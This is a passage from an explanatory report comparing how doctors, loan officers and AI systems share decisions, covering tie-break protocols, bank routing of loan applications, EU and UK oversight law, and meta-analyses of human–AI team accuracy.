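The formula assumes yes-or-no answers and independent errors. For MRI it gives 87 per cent, the same as the simulation. The only difference from a human-first protocol is that disagreements are settled by someone new to the case instead of the doctor who has already given an answer. By the same formula, the human-first radiologists settled only about 47 per cent of their disagreements with the AI correctly, whereas a radiologist new to the case would be right about 76 per cent of the time.

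In the X-ray study, doctors settled their own disagreements with the AI about as well as a second doctor would have, so the two protocols performed almost equally well. In the ECG study, the second doctor was right only 54 per cent of the time, while the formula implies that the AI was right in about two thirds of disagreements. Asking a second doctor was therefore worse than leaving the decision to the AI.

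This can work even if the AI is less accurate than the doctors. Cabitza and colleagues calculate that if doctors are right 85 per cent of the time, an AI that is about 70 per cent accurate would raise the team's accuracy to 90 per cent. The AI's mistakes do limited damage because, unless the first doctor makes the same mistake, they only send the case to another doctor.

The AI-first group was the most accurate in the ECG study, at 82 per cent, but the protocol alone is unlikely to explain that figure. If these doctors were as accurate unaided as those in the human-first group, they would have had to resolve about 91 per cent of their disagreements with the AI correctly, compared with about 58 per cent in the human-first group. The researchers assigned doctors to the two groups at random, but with only 44 people, the AI-first group may have been better at reading ECGs to begin with. In the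 MRI study, the two protocols used different halves of the images, so some of the 7-point gap may reflect easier cases.

Cabitza and colleagues also describe the simulated protocol as significantly better than every other protocol in the MRI and endoscopy studies. However, they calculated its margin of error from the number of simulation runs, which they could increase at will. The true uncertainty comes mainly from the number of doctors and cases, so the simulated figures are less precise than they look. The protocol's 1-point lead in the X-ray study, which the researchers do not call significant, is based on 18 images.

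### Independent judgements in ten datasets

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested the same rule on a much larger scale in *Beyond AI advice*. They call the rule a hybrid confirmation tree and compare it with the usual arrangement, in which one person decides after receiving the AI's advice.

Like Cabitza and colleagues, they recombined recorded judgements, using ten datasets from earlier experiments with about 41,800 judgements by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. Four datasets were medical, two on skin cancer and two on colonoscopy, and included judgements by dermatologists and experienced endoscopists. In the other six, participants judged, for example, whether a hotel review was fake, a video was a deepfake, or an offender would be rearrested. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time overall. For each case, the researchers formed every possible pair of people who had judged it without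 AI, took one person's judgement first and used the other's to break ties.

The tie-break rule was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled advantage was 4.45 points (95 per cent interval 3.7 to 5.3). Berger and colleagues also compared the rule with 16 conditions in which the AI explained its advice. The rule did better in 11, about equally well in two and worse in three, all involving fake hotel reviews, which people could spot only 51 per cent of the time.

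The next table shows what happened when the first person and the AI disagreed.

| | Person receives AI advice | Second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: final answer correct | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: final answer correct | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their first answer, whether it was right or wrong. The second person, who broke ties, had no first answer to defend and so sided with the AI much more often, including when it was wrong. Tie-breakers did worst when the AI was wrong because people and AI tend to find the same cases difficult.

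The rule does better because the AI was right in most disagreements. The AI was right and the person wrong in 21 per cent of all cases, and the reverse was true in 13 per cent. A second person therefore gains about 7.8 points in the first group, or 21 × (0.71 − 0.34), and loses about 4.3 in the second, or 13 × (0.80 − 0.47). The difference of 3.5 points is slightly below the pooled estimate, which comes from a different model. If the AI were usually wrong when it disagreed with people, the rule would do worse than giving them its advice.

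The tie-break rule can also do much worse than the AI alone. The AI detected fake hotel reviews with 87 per cent accuracy, and people with 51 per cent. With those figures, the formula gives the rule an accuracy of only about 70 per cent. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that in this dataset, people would have done at least as well as the rule by taking more of the AI's advice.

Another reason for caution is that the tie-break rule used more labour. It needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, while the advised person worked alone. Two people who both had AI advice might have done even better, but the researchers did not test such a team.

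The result depends heavily on the second person's skill. Berger and colleagues took the five datasets in which the same people had judged with and without advice, and sorted those people into three groups by their accuracy without AI. Compared with receiving AI advice, people in the weakest group were 17 points more accurate when paired with a strong tie-breaker, but 1 point less accurate when paired with a weak one. A hospital could therefore let junior doctors judge first and reserve its senior doctors for disagreements.

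### A cheaper way to divide the cases

*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues, 2023) suggests that hospitals could get the same accuracy with far less work. The study used 414 chest X-rays of patients with severe breathing problems. Nine physicians had judged whether the X-rays showed signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a dangerous lung condition.

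| Arrangement | Accuracy | Physician readings per 100 X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 80.8% | 100 |
| AI alone | 84.7% | 0 |
| Physician first, AI decides if the physician is unsure | 82.4% | 100 |
| AI first, physician decides if the AI is unsure | 86.9% | 21 |
| Weighted average of physician and AI | 87.1% | 100 |
| Second physician settles disagreements | 87.1% | 123 |

Calling a second physician was about as accurate as letting the AI decide and refer only the cases where its confidence was low, but took about six times as many readings. The AI's level of confidence was a good indicator of when it might be wrong. The physicians said they were very unsure about fewer than 6 per cent of X-rays, and some were overconfident, so using the AI only when they asked for help lost much of its potential benefit.

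But the arrangement with fewer readings is not human-in-the-loop for the 79 per cent of X-rays that no physician reads. Physicians have no authority or influence over those cases. Sending every case to a physician, with a second physician for disagreements, keeps a person in each decision, but it required 102 more readings per 100 X-rays in this study and added almost no accuracy.

### Who is in control when nobody sees the AI's answer

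Berger and colleagues say that their tie-break rule maintains human agency because a human approves every final choice. This is true of the humans as a group, since no answer takes effect unless at least one of them gave it. It is less true of the first expert, whose answer is final only if the AI agrees. An ordinary advisory protocol would let her override the AI when it disagrees.

In the ten datasets, people who received AI advice gave up their first answer in about 10 per cent of all cases. The tie-break rule would replace the first person's answer with the second person's in about 22 per cent, more than twice as often. The first person would lose influence because the rule would make these changes without her decision.

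The second expert has more influence than the first because her answer settles every case that reaches her. But nobody shows her the two answers she is choosing between, and she may not know that she is breaking a tie.

The researchers did not ask either expert how this feels, and they could not have done so with these data. They recombined judgements from people who thought they were answering alone or with AI advice, and none of these people had an answer replaced by a colleague's.

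Experts who worked under the rule might also behave differently from those in the simulations. The first doctor may take less care if she knows that someone will check her answer. The second may look harder if she knows that she sees only disputed cases, or she may start to expect disease that her colleague missed. Any of these changes would alter the accuracy figures, and the recorded judgements cannot show which would happen.

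A hospital would also have to decide what to tell the first doctor afterwards. If she never hears about the disputed cases, she won't learn from the diagnoses that a colleague replaced. Cabitza and colleagues mention a version in which the first doctor sees the second doctor's findings and the two can discuss them. This would give her back a say in the decision, but she would again have a first answer to defend, which is the problem the rule avoids.

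## Who may overrule the system in lending

The tie-break rule brings in a second expert when the first disagrees with the AI. German banks do something similar when their system cannot reach a clear result, so an employee's power to overrule the system depends partly on the result it gives an application.

Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, traced this routing for consumer loans of up to about €1 million. They held a roundtable with 13 experts and interviewed 19, ten of whom worked for lenders. The others included people from the financial regulator and Schufa, Germany's main credit-scoring agency. According to the interviewees, the banks' own systems apply rules written by people and do not use machine learning, so the study concerns automated recommendations in general. It describes how the work is organised but does not measure the systems' accuracy or how much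 control staff feel they have.

### One application through a German bank

One adviser told the researchers about a man who had accepted a severance payment because he was about to retire. The payment easily covered the ten months until his pension would start. Suppose he asks his branch for €15,000 to replace his kitchen.

The bank's managers have already shaped the answer by choosing the system's rules. A front-desk adviser helps the man fill in the application. The system combines the bank's own rating, based on his income, spending and account history, with a credit score from an agency such as Schufa, and shows the result as a traffic light. Green means the adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means she should reject it. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation, so she passes the application to a risk analyst, who considers further criteria and decides largely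 independently of the system.

The form has no suitable place for a severance payment, so the man appears to have no income and gets a red light. A yellow light would have sent his case to an analyst, but the system refers only unclear results, and its rules give a clear result for people with no income. Routing by uncertainty fails here because the system lacks the fact that would make the case uncertain.

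The adviser therefore has to notice the problem herself and take the application out of the automated process. Züger and colleagues call this special case handling and found that banks allow and value it. Another interviewee remembered a home loan for parents on parental leave that went through only because a colleague suggested handling the whole application by hand.

| Point in the process | Who acts | What that person can decide |
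|---|---|---|
| Before anyone applies | Managers | The rules, and therefore which colour most applicants get |
| Data entry | Adviser, or the applicant online | Nothing formally, but the entries affect the colour |
| Green or red light | Adviser | Little or nothing, if the case is clear |
| Yellow light | Risk analyst | Whether to approve the loan |
| Case that does not fit the form | Adviser and colleagues | Whether to process the application by hand |

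The adviser's authority when the light is green or red is not entirely clear. Züger and colleagues write that advisers, and especially analysts, have a mandate to overwrite recommendations. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary from the Berlin research institute behind the project, says that front-desk staff have no decision-making authority in clear cases. Banks may differ, or the adviser's authority may consist mostly of deciding that a case isn't clear.

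She has more influence than authority, since the colour depends on what she enters. An online applicant has to enter the information alone, often with no free-text field for explanations. Züger and colleagues point out that with further automation, the applicant could become the only person left in the loop.

Giving employees more discretion can also hurt customers. One adviser described colleagues who turned down a business because an earlier customer in the same industry had defaulted. A financial researcher had heard a lender say it would refuse even a promising consumer loan if the employee had a bad feeling about it. If this is common, employees can refuse an application the system marks green on instinct, but need a special procedure to approve one it marks red.

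### What makes staff reluctant to overrule

Formal authority to overrule the system is of little use to employees who expect to suffer for using it. Züger and colleagues found that staff may be less willing to depart from a recommendation if they fear serious consequences for individual mistakes. Staff have more to fear from approving a bad loan than from refusing a good one, because a default is recorded while a mistaken refusal goes unnoticed.

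Bonuses can also change how employees use their authority to overrule the system, without changing the authority itself. A bonus based on the amount lent gives them a reason to take risks, while one based on accurate forecasts gives them a reason to be cautious.

Some staff also misunderstood the system they were overruling. Employees who used it every day called it AI, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules, and even some experts overestimated what it could do. An adviser who believes the system has learned from millions of loans might hesitate to contradict it, even though the red light comes from a rule that a manager wrote without thinking of severance payments.

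Having to justify an override can also discourage it. The clearest description comes from hiring, not lending. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used automated systems at work. A recruiting director said that his team usually followed the AI's recommendation: "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team." Agreeing required no explanation. A bank could remove this difference by asking for reasons for every decision, though officers would then have more to write.

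### An experiment on disagreeing with an algorithm

Making overrides easier is only worthwhile if staff override the right recommendations. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either saw the algorithm's rationale or did not. Joint decisions were better than those of the humans or the algorithm alone (complementarity), but the size of the benefit varied across the four conditions.

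In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu attributes the benefit to a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected the algorithm's mistakes. The algorithm was already highly accurate, and following it was usually sensible. When evaluators disagreed with it too often, decisions got worse.

An evaluator who corrects more of an algorithm's mistakes can still make more errors overall. Suppose an algorithm is right on 900 of 1,000 loan applications. One evaluator overrides it 40 times and is right in 30 of those cases, which raises the number of correct decisions to 920. Another overrides it 200 times and corrects 60 mistakes but also reverses 140 correct recommendations, so the number falls to 820.

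When the algorithm's recommendation seemed to contradict its listed reasons, evaluators were more likely to disagree with it, and more likely to be right when they did. For example, it might recommend refusing the baker a loan while listing her perfect repayment record among its main reasons. Showing evaluators the rationale made their overrides more selective but not much more frequent. Evaluators who reached decisions differently from the algorithm also disagreed with it more, but without adding any value.

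This is a more useful role for explanations than persuading people to accept advice. A bank that wants good overrides could have its software flag cases where the listed reasons conflict with the recommendation. But this only helps when a mistake produces such a conflict. The system that gave the retiring man a red light had no record of his severance payment, so its reasons were consistent with its recommendation.

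Lu calls the arrangement structured disagreement, and the university's introduction says that officers did better when "encouraged to critically evaluate" the AI's advice. But Lu describes varying the information on officers' screens, not any instruction to be critical, so the experiment is poor evidence that telling staff to be sceptical would help.

Lu reports that working together reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing approvals that ended in default. He gives no figures for either in the interview, and an increase in defaults too small to be statistically significant could still matter to a lender. The results concern the quality of decisions, not how much control the evaluators felt.

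Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* describes a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company with similar results. Evaluators made the best decisions when they had both a lot of information and the machine's explanations, a combination that also reduced gender bias. The two articles have two researchers in common and test the same two factors, so they may draw on the same data and should probably not count as independent confirmation.

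### Small-business lending in Zhejiang

At the Chinese lender that Chen and colleagues studied, in Zhejiang province, officers made the lending decisions until 2020. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI system decided every application by itself. The company then brought officers back, partly because regulators had capped its interest rate at 24 per cent, so it could no longer charge risky customers enough to cover their risk. It also wanted to reach a broader group of small businesses. Soft information presumably matters more for these businesses, and the company's officers added more value when they used it.

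A customer officer now helps the business owner apply. The AI model analyses over 20,000 variables and recommends whether to approve the loan and with what amount, interest rate and term. The company randomly assigns the application to a loan officer, who sees the recommendation and then meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about half an hour. This is an AI-first protocol in which the loan officer makes the final decision on everything. He must document his reasons whether or not he agrees with the AI.

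Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 experienced officers approved in 2024. The table compares the average terms that the AI recommended with those that the officers chose. (One yuan is worth roughly 12 euro cents.)

| | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
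| Profit per loan | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

The officers had a lot of actual influence. They lent more than the AI's terms would have allowed, for longer and at lower rates, and the researchers estimate that the company earned about 9 per cent more per loan as a result. But the officers' average contribution was only 0.21 percentage points as a share of the money lent, and they reduced profits on about 43 per cent of the loans.

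The comparison may overstate the officers' performance, because they earned this extra profit by lending about 27 per cent more. The only funding cost deducted for this money is the rate at which banks lend to each other. If the company had instead lent this extra money to similar customers on the AI's terms, its profit would have been roughly 12,109 × 1.27, or 15,400 yuan, more than the officers achieved. But it may not have found enough such customers, since it faced strong competition and the AI's rates were high.

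The estimate also assumes that borrowers would have accepted the AI's higher rates and been equally likely to default on its smaller loans. It overstates the AI's profit if some borrowers would have gone to a competitor, and understates it if smaller loans are easier to repay.

### When officers added less

The circumstances in which officers decided seem to have mattered more than their average contribution. Chen and colleagues report these effects as fractions of a standard deviation (6.16 percentage points), which the next table converts into percentage points of the amount lent.

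| Circumstances | Associated change in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|
| Officer recorded soft information, such as family support | +0.2 to +0.5 |
| Personal ties, weak monitoring or pressure to meet targets | −0.6 to −1.0 |
| Signs of distrust in the AI, or of fatigue | −0.2 to −1.5 |

The average contribution was 0.21 points, so any of the larger negative effects would be enough to make an officer worse than the AI. The researchers measured pressure to meet targets by whether an officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues, and fatigue by whether the officer decided at peak hours or around national holidays. Officers used their authority to overrule less well under these conditions, although the authority itself was the same.

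Distrust in the AI is harder to identify from this sort of data. The researchers counted an officer's request for facts that the AI had already processed as one sign of distrust, but a careful officer might ask for them as a check. Another sign was that the borrower had loans elsewhere, which reflects the complexity of the case more than the officer's attitude. One officer did tell the researchers that "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model". This expresses confidence, but the study did not measure perceived control.

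In July 2024, the company began to judge officers explicitly on loan quality, including the default rate, as well as quantity. Afterwards, soft information added more value, and conflicts of interest did less damage. But the signs of distrust and fatigue were associated with larger losses than before. Officers judged on defaults may work harder to learn about borrowers, and may also second-guess good recommendations more often. The comparison covers two halves of one year, so other changes at the company or in the economy may have contributed.

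### What approved loans cannot show

The study includes only loans that officers approved, because privacy law prevents the company from keeping information about rejected applicants. This leaves out half of the possible combinations.

| AI recommends | Officer decides | In the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Approves, often on different terms | Yes |
| Approval | Refuses | No |
| Refusal | Approves | Yes |
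| Refusal | Refuses | No |

Chen and colleagues argue that the missing cases do not affect their conclusions. The company told them that officers rarely refuse a loan the AI has approved, so the officer and the AI both refused nearly all the missing applications. When the two agree, the officer does not change the outcome.

This argument is reasonable, but it depends heavily on how rare such refusals are. An average loan on the AI's terms earns 12,109 yuan, and officers add an average of 1,044 yuan to each loan they approve. Wrongly refusing one good loan could therefore cost the company as much as officers gain on nearly 12 others, though less if it lends the money to someone else. But refusing a customer who would never have repaid could save the whole principal. Leaving these refusals out could therefore make the officers look better or worse than they are.

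The study also cannot show how accurately the AI or the officers decided who should get a loan, since that requires knowing what would have happened to the rejected applicants. It cannot show how often officers overruled the AI either, because the total number of applications is missing. Its results are mainly about how officers changed loan terms and approved applicants whom the AI would have refused.

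Defaults were too rare to analyse. The company usually recovers at least what it lent, partly because China has no personal bankruptcy and partly because the company's collectors may pressure a borrower's relatives and business partners. A loan can therefore profit the lender and still ruin the customer, so higher profits do not show that the officers' larger loans were good for borrowers.

The Zhejiang study, the experiment on disagreement and the one with the lenders' slider are together decent evidence for letting lending staff overrule a system when they have information it lacks. The evidence for letting them overrule it whenever they feel confident is much weaker.

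### Staff who must explain decisions they cannot change

Some banks let the AI make the lending decision but have kept the employee who announces it. *'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) studies one of them, a German bank with about 135,000 employees. Mayer observed the work for about 31 days between 2019 and 2025 and talked to 55 loan consultants and 15 customers.

Before 2017, consultants could approve a borderline loan at a higher interest rate or take a customer's circumstances into account. The bank then introduced a machine-learning tool that decides whether to grant a loan and on what conditions. The consultant enters the customer's data and clicks "make a decision". If the tool refuses the loan, it produces a page of brief reasons, such as "unstable financial situation".

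Consultants often could not understand these reasons. One asked how someone with an above-average income and no debts could be refused. They also worried about their jobs, since a customer could type in the data at home. So they hid the page, for instance by keeping the screen turned away, and gave reasons of their own, a practice Mayer and colleagues call masking. One said it was convenient to blame inflation or the currency market for a new income threshold, because the customer could not know otherwise.

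Masking gives the customer a false idea of who is in control. The consultant explains the decision in an expert's terms, though she knows that she did not make it. Unlike the officer with the fake slider, she does not believe she is in control, but she tries to make the customer believe it.

The consultants' explanations didn't work very well. One consultant blamed a customer's credit history. When the customer said he had no outstanding debts, the consultant insisted that there must be an entry he didn't know about. Customers seldom argued, because they assumed the consultant knew best, but some planned to try another bank. Since most people apply for a loan only once in several years, consultants rarely learned that their explanations had failed.

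The researchers also studied seed sorters at a biotechnology company, who had lost the power to make decisions to a machine in much the same way. The sorters also began by masking, telling the managers who shipped the seed that a batch had failed because of its colour. But they dealt with the same managers every week, who complained that this was too vague to be useful. The sorters then studied the machine's images until they could explain what its results meant for a particular batch. They never regained the power to overrule the machine, but managers came to rely on their advice.

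A bank could learn from this by telling consultants which explanations customers had found unconvincing, but it would still have to give them real reasons to pass on. Lee and colleagues interviewed five finance workers who had to explain the decisions of automated systems that approved or refused loans. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," said one. The workers wanted real reasons they could give customers.

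A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations, one approved and the other refused, and could only tell the second that he was sorry. Other officers described customers whose bankruptcies followed medical problems or natural disasters. They thought the system had missed this context, and it gave them little opportunity to add it. They wanted to know what a customer could change to be approved, and they wanted a way to correct such cases.

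Unlike the bankers, the six healthcare workers could reject the AI's suggestions, and doing so was an expected part of their job. They wanted help with checking the AI, such as warnings that a scan differed from its training images. To a radiologist, an "explanation" was therefore something to check, while to a banker it was something to tell a customer.

Lee and colleagues call the bankers' problem an accountability–authority asymmetry, meaning that people answer for decisions they have little or no power to make. Participants in the story experiments on loan teams also tended to hold the human responsible when the partner was an AI. The bankers faced this problem in practice, with the customer sitting in front of them.

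The interviews included too few people to show how common this is, and the two groups differed in profession as well as authority. Neither Mayer and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues measured perceived control with a scale or reported how accurate the systems were. Both studies suggest that staff know when they have lost the power to decide. This makes sense, because a consultant who disagrees with a refusal immediately finds that they cannot change it.

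### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts arrangements like the one at the bank Mayer and colleagues studied. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. When the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

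The rule covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, so a bank might try to avoid it by having an employee click "approve". Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require human involvement to be more than a token gesture, and the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The consultants who could only enter data would not meet this standard, but a risk analyst who reconsiders a yellow case probably would.

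The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (case C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the credit agency Schufa. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the agency claimed not to have made the decision and the bank could not explain the score.

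Züger and colleagues read the ruling as also covering any process in which an employee accepts a system's recommendation without further thought. The court's reasoning supports this, although the case was about an outside agency's score. On either reading, a bank cannot rely on an employee's signature alone and has to consider how much the score determines the result.

The rate of agreement with the system alone is not enough to determine actual influence. A bank could learn more by having staff judge a sample of applications before they see the system's light.

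Züger and colleagues quote the Court's later ruling, C-203/22, as requiring organisations to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that people can understand how their data affected an automated decision. A consultant's story about a new income threshold would not meet this requirement if the system had applied none. A bank that leaves its staff to invent reasons therefore risks telling customers something that conflicts with what it would have to disclose on request.

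### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The GDPR protects the applicant, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, decide not to use the system, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

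Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every loan. A bank might comply even if decisions take effect by default, as long as someone can understand and reverse them. But a system whose refusals nobody at the bank can reverse would be hard to reconcile with the article.

Under the Act, most AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness are high-risk. The baker would be covered if she borrowed in her own name, but probably not if her company took out the loan. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and this exclusion may apply to many of the traffic-light systems that Züger and colleagues found. The GDPR has no such exclusion, so a bank with a simple rule-based system could fall outside Article 14 and still have to comply with Article 22.

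These duties do not apply yet. *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by their use, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

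The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as a person's reliability. The government can specify by regulation what does and doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

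The UK restricts full automation less than the EU does. Lenders no longer need one of the three exceptions unless the decision relies on especially sensitive data, such as information about health. They must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, get human intervention and contest the result. A British bank could lawfully let an AI refuse loans by itself, but it would need someone who could reconsider a refusal if the customer objected.

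### Legal control and felt control

The European and British rules concern whether people have real power to intervene, and none requires a bank to find out whether its staff feel in control. The closest requirement in Article 14 is that the person overseeing the system can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Too strong a feeling of control could make this harder, since she might not notice how much the system was guiding her.

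Employees' sense of control does not show whether their involvement in lending decisions is meaningful. An officer whose slider does nothing could give high ratings on every survey item about control, while a risk analyst who reverses a third of the recommendations he receives might feel like a small part of a large machine. If many employees say that they cannot overrule the system, a regulator has good reason to investigate, but reassuring answers should count for much less. The regulator would learn more from checking how many refusals staff reversed in the past year, how long each reversal took, and whether staff lost bonuses for making them.

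## How the AI's accuracy changes the value of control and the feeling of it

The value of being able to overrule an AI system changes a lot as the system becomes more accurate. The EU's rules on human oversight, however, apply to a lending system whether it is right 80 or 99 per cent of the time.

### The break-even point with a better AI

In the earlier bank example, the officer was right on 75 per cent of 1,000 old applications and the AI on 85. Suppose the bank buys a new system that is right on 95 per cent, while the officer stays as good as he was. Both are now right on 725 applications and both are wrong on 25. Only the officer is right on another 25, and only the AI is right on 225. By the same formula as before,

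final number correct = 725 + 25s + 225r,

where s is the share of his 25 correct answers that he keeps, and r is the share of the AI's 225 good corrections that he accepts. The team matches the AI when 25s = 225(1 − r).

| | Old AI (85%) | New AI (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 280 | 250 |
| Disagreements in which the officer is right | 90 (32%) | 25 (10%) |
| Correct decisions if s = 0.7 and r = 0.6 | 837 | about 878 |
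| Shortfall against the AI alone | 13 | about 72 |
| r needed to match the AI if s = 0.7 | 67% | 92% |
| r needed to match the AI if s = 1 | 53% | 89% |
| Most correct decisions possible | 940 | 975 |

If the officer's habits don't change, he gets about 41 more decisions right than he did with the old system. But the bank now loses more than five times as many correct decisions through his involvement as before. Even if he never gives up a correct answer, he has to accept about 89 per cent of the AI's good corrections to match the AI's accuracy.

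Rearranging the break-even condition gives s ÷ (1 − r) = 9. To break even, the officer must be nine times as likely to keep his own judgment when only he is right as when only the AI is. With the old system, he needed to be only about twice as likely. A general feeling that the applicant is trustworthy is unlikely to meet the new standard, but a document that the system never received might.

With the new AI, a free right to overrule can add at most 25 correct decisions to the AI's 950. An officer who always insists on his own answer loses 200. If he seldom overrules the AI, the bank loses little by leaving his formal authority intact, but it can't expect much benefit from encouraging him to overrule more often.

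This reasoning depends on an average, and the AI may be much worse on some kinds of application. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 applicants have something unusual in their file that the AI cannot take into account, such as roadworks or a severance payment. The AI is right on only 20 of these, and on 930 of the other 960. If the officer knows the missing facts and gets 36 of the 40 right, the bank should let him decide those and leave the rest to the AI. Together they would get 966 right, 16 more than the AI alone, but it is difficult to recognise which 40 applications the officer should decide.

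The AI's accuracy may also fall when conditions change. If energy prices double and the new system's accuracy drops to 75 per cent, it is no better than the officer, assuming he copes with the change. Any ability he has to tell good advice from bad then makes the team more accurate than either alone. But the bank may not notice the drop until borrowers default, and the officer will have learned from experience to defer to the system.

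People also may not improve on an AI's decisions in unfamiliar conditions. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, cites Liu and colleagues (2021), who studied cases unlike those the AI had learned from. In three difficult tasks, people working with the AI did no better than the AI alone. Knowing that conditions have changed therefore seems a weaker reason to overrule an accurate AI than knowing a particular fact it lacks.

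### What the meta-analyses found

Experiments show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed every result as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

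| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| … where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| … in tasks with fixed options to decide between | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| … in tasks that involved creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

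AI usually helped people, but on average, teams of people and AI did not outperform the better of the two working alone. They did where people were better than the AI, but where the AI was better, they were less accurate than the AI alone. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results mostly concern arrangements like the bank's.

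One of the experiments used the same interface and drew participants from the same source for several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. When the task was to identify birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone again 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

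A rough calculation supports this, assuming that people's errors were independent of the AI's. When participants disagreed with the AI about birds, they chose the right answer about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent if they had always kept their own answer. With the hotel reviews they chose correctly about 60 per cent of the time, less than the 69 per cent they would have got by always following the AI. Experienced specialists may be more like the people identifying birds, but as AI improves, more of them will be in the position of the people reading hotel reviews.

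Results varied widely, and almost all of the variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any one protocol. Comparing a team with the better of two imprecisely measured scores is also slightly unfair to the team, because the better score is more likely to have been raised by chance. *Confirmation bias* reports that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

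A newer synthesis suggests that generative AI has not changed the general pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps the one in the earlier review, so it isn't clear that teams have fallen further behind.

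Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the new synthesis included a test of the AI alone, so most of the research still cannot show whether involving a person improved on the AI alone. Teams did better in studies where people and AI handled different parts of the task, but those studies may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process and acknowledge that the agents may have missed studies or extracted wrong numbers.

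Neither synthesis says how much control people felt. The 2026 one excluded papers that measured only people's subjective experience.

### Doctors with stronger models

Medical trials show that much of an AI's advantage can be lost when a doctor uses it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76 per cent, and those with only conventional resources scored 74. The model alone scored 16 points more than the conventional group, so doctors with access to it achieved about an eighth of the possible gain.

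In the later trial by Everett and colleagues, the doctors gained roughly half or more of the AI's advantage. This may be because that AI also commented on the doctors' answers, but the two trials differed in other ways too.

People with less experience can gain even more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those who used a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, against 32.4 per cent for the others. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3 per cent of students with the model chose correctly and none without it did. The model therefore presumably supplied nearly all of the correct answers in that case, leaving the students little influence beyond accepting them. The comparison with students working alone cannot show whether students using the model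 did better than the model would have by itself.

### Whether people feel less in control of a more accurate AI

Nobody seems to have varied an AI's accuracy and measured how much control experts felt. The closest experiments either measured trust instead, or kept the accuracy the same and varied the choices people had.

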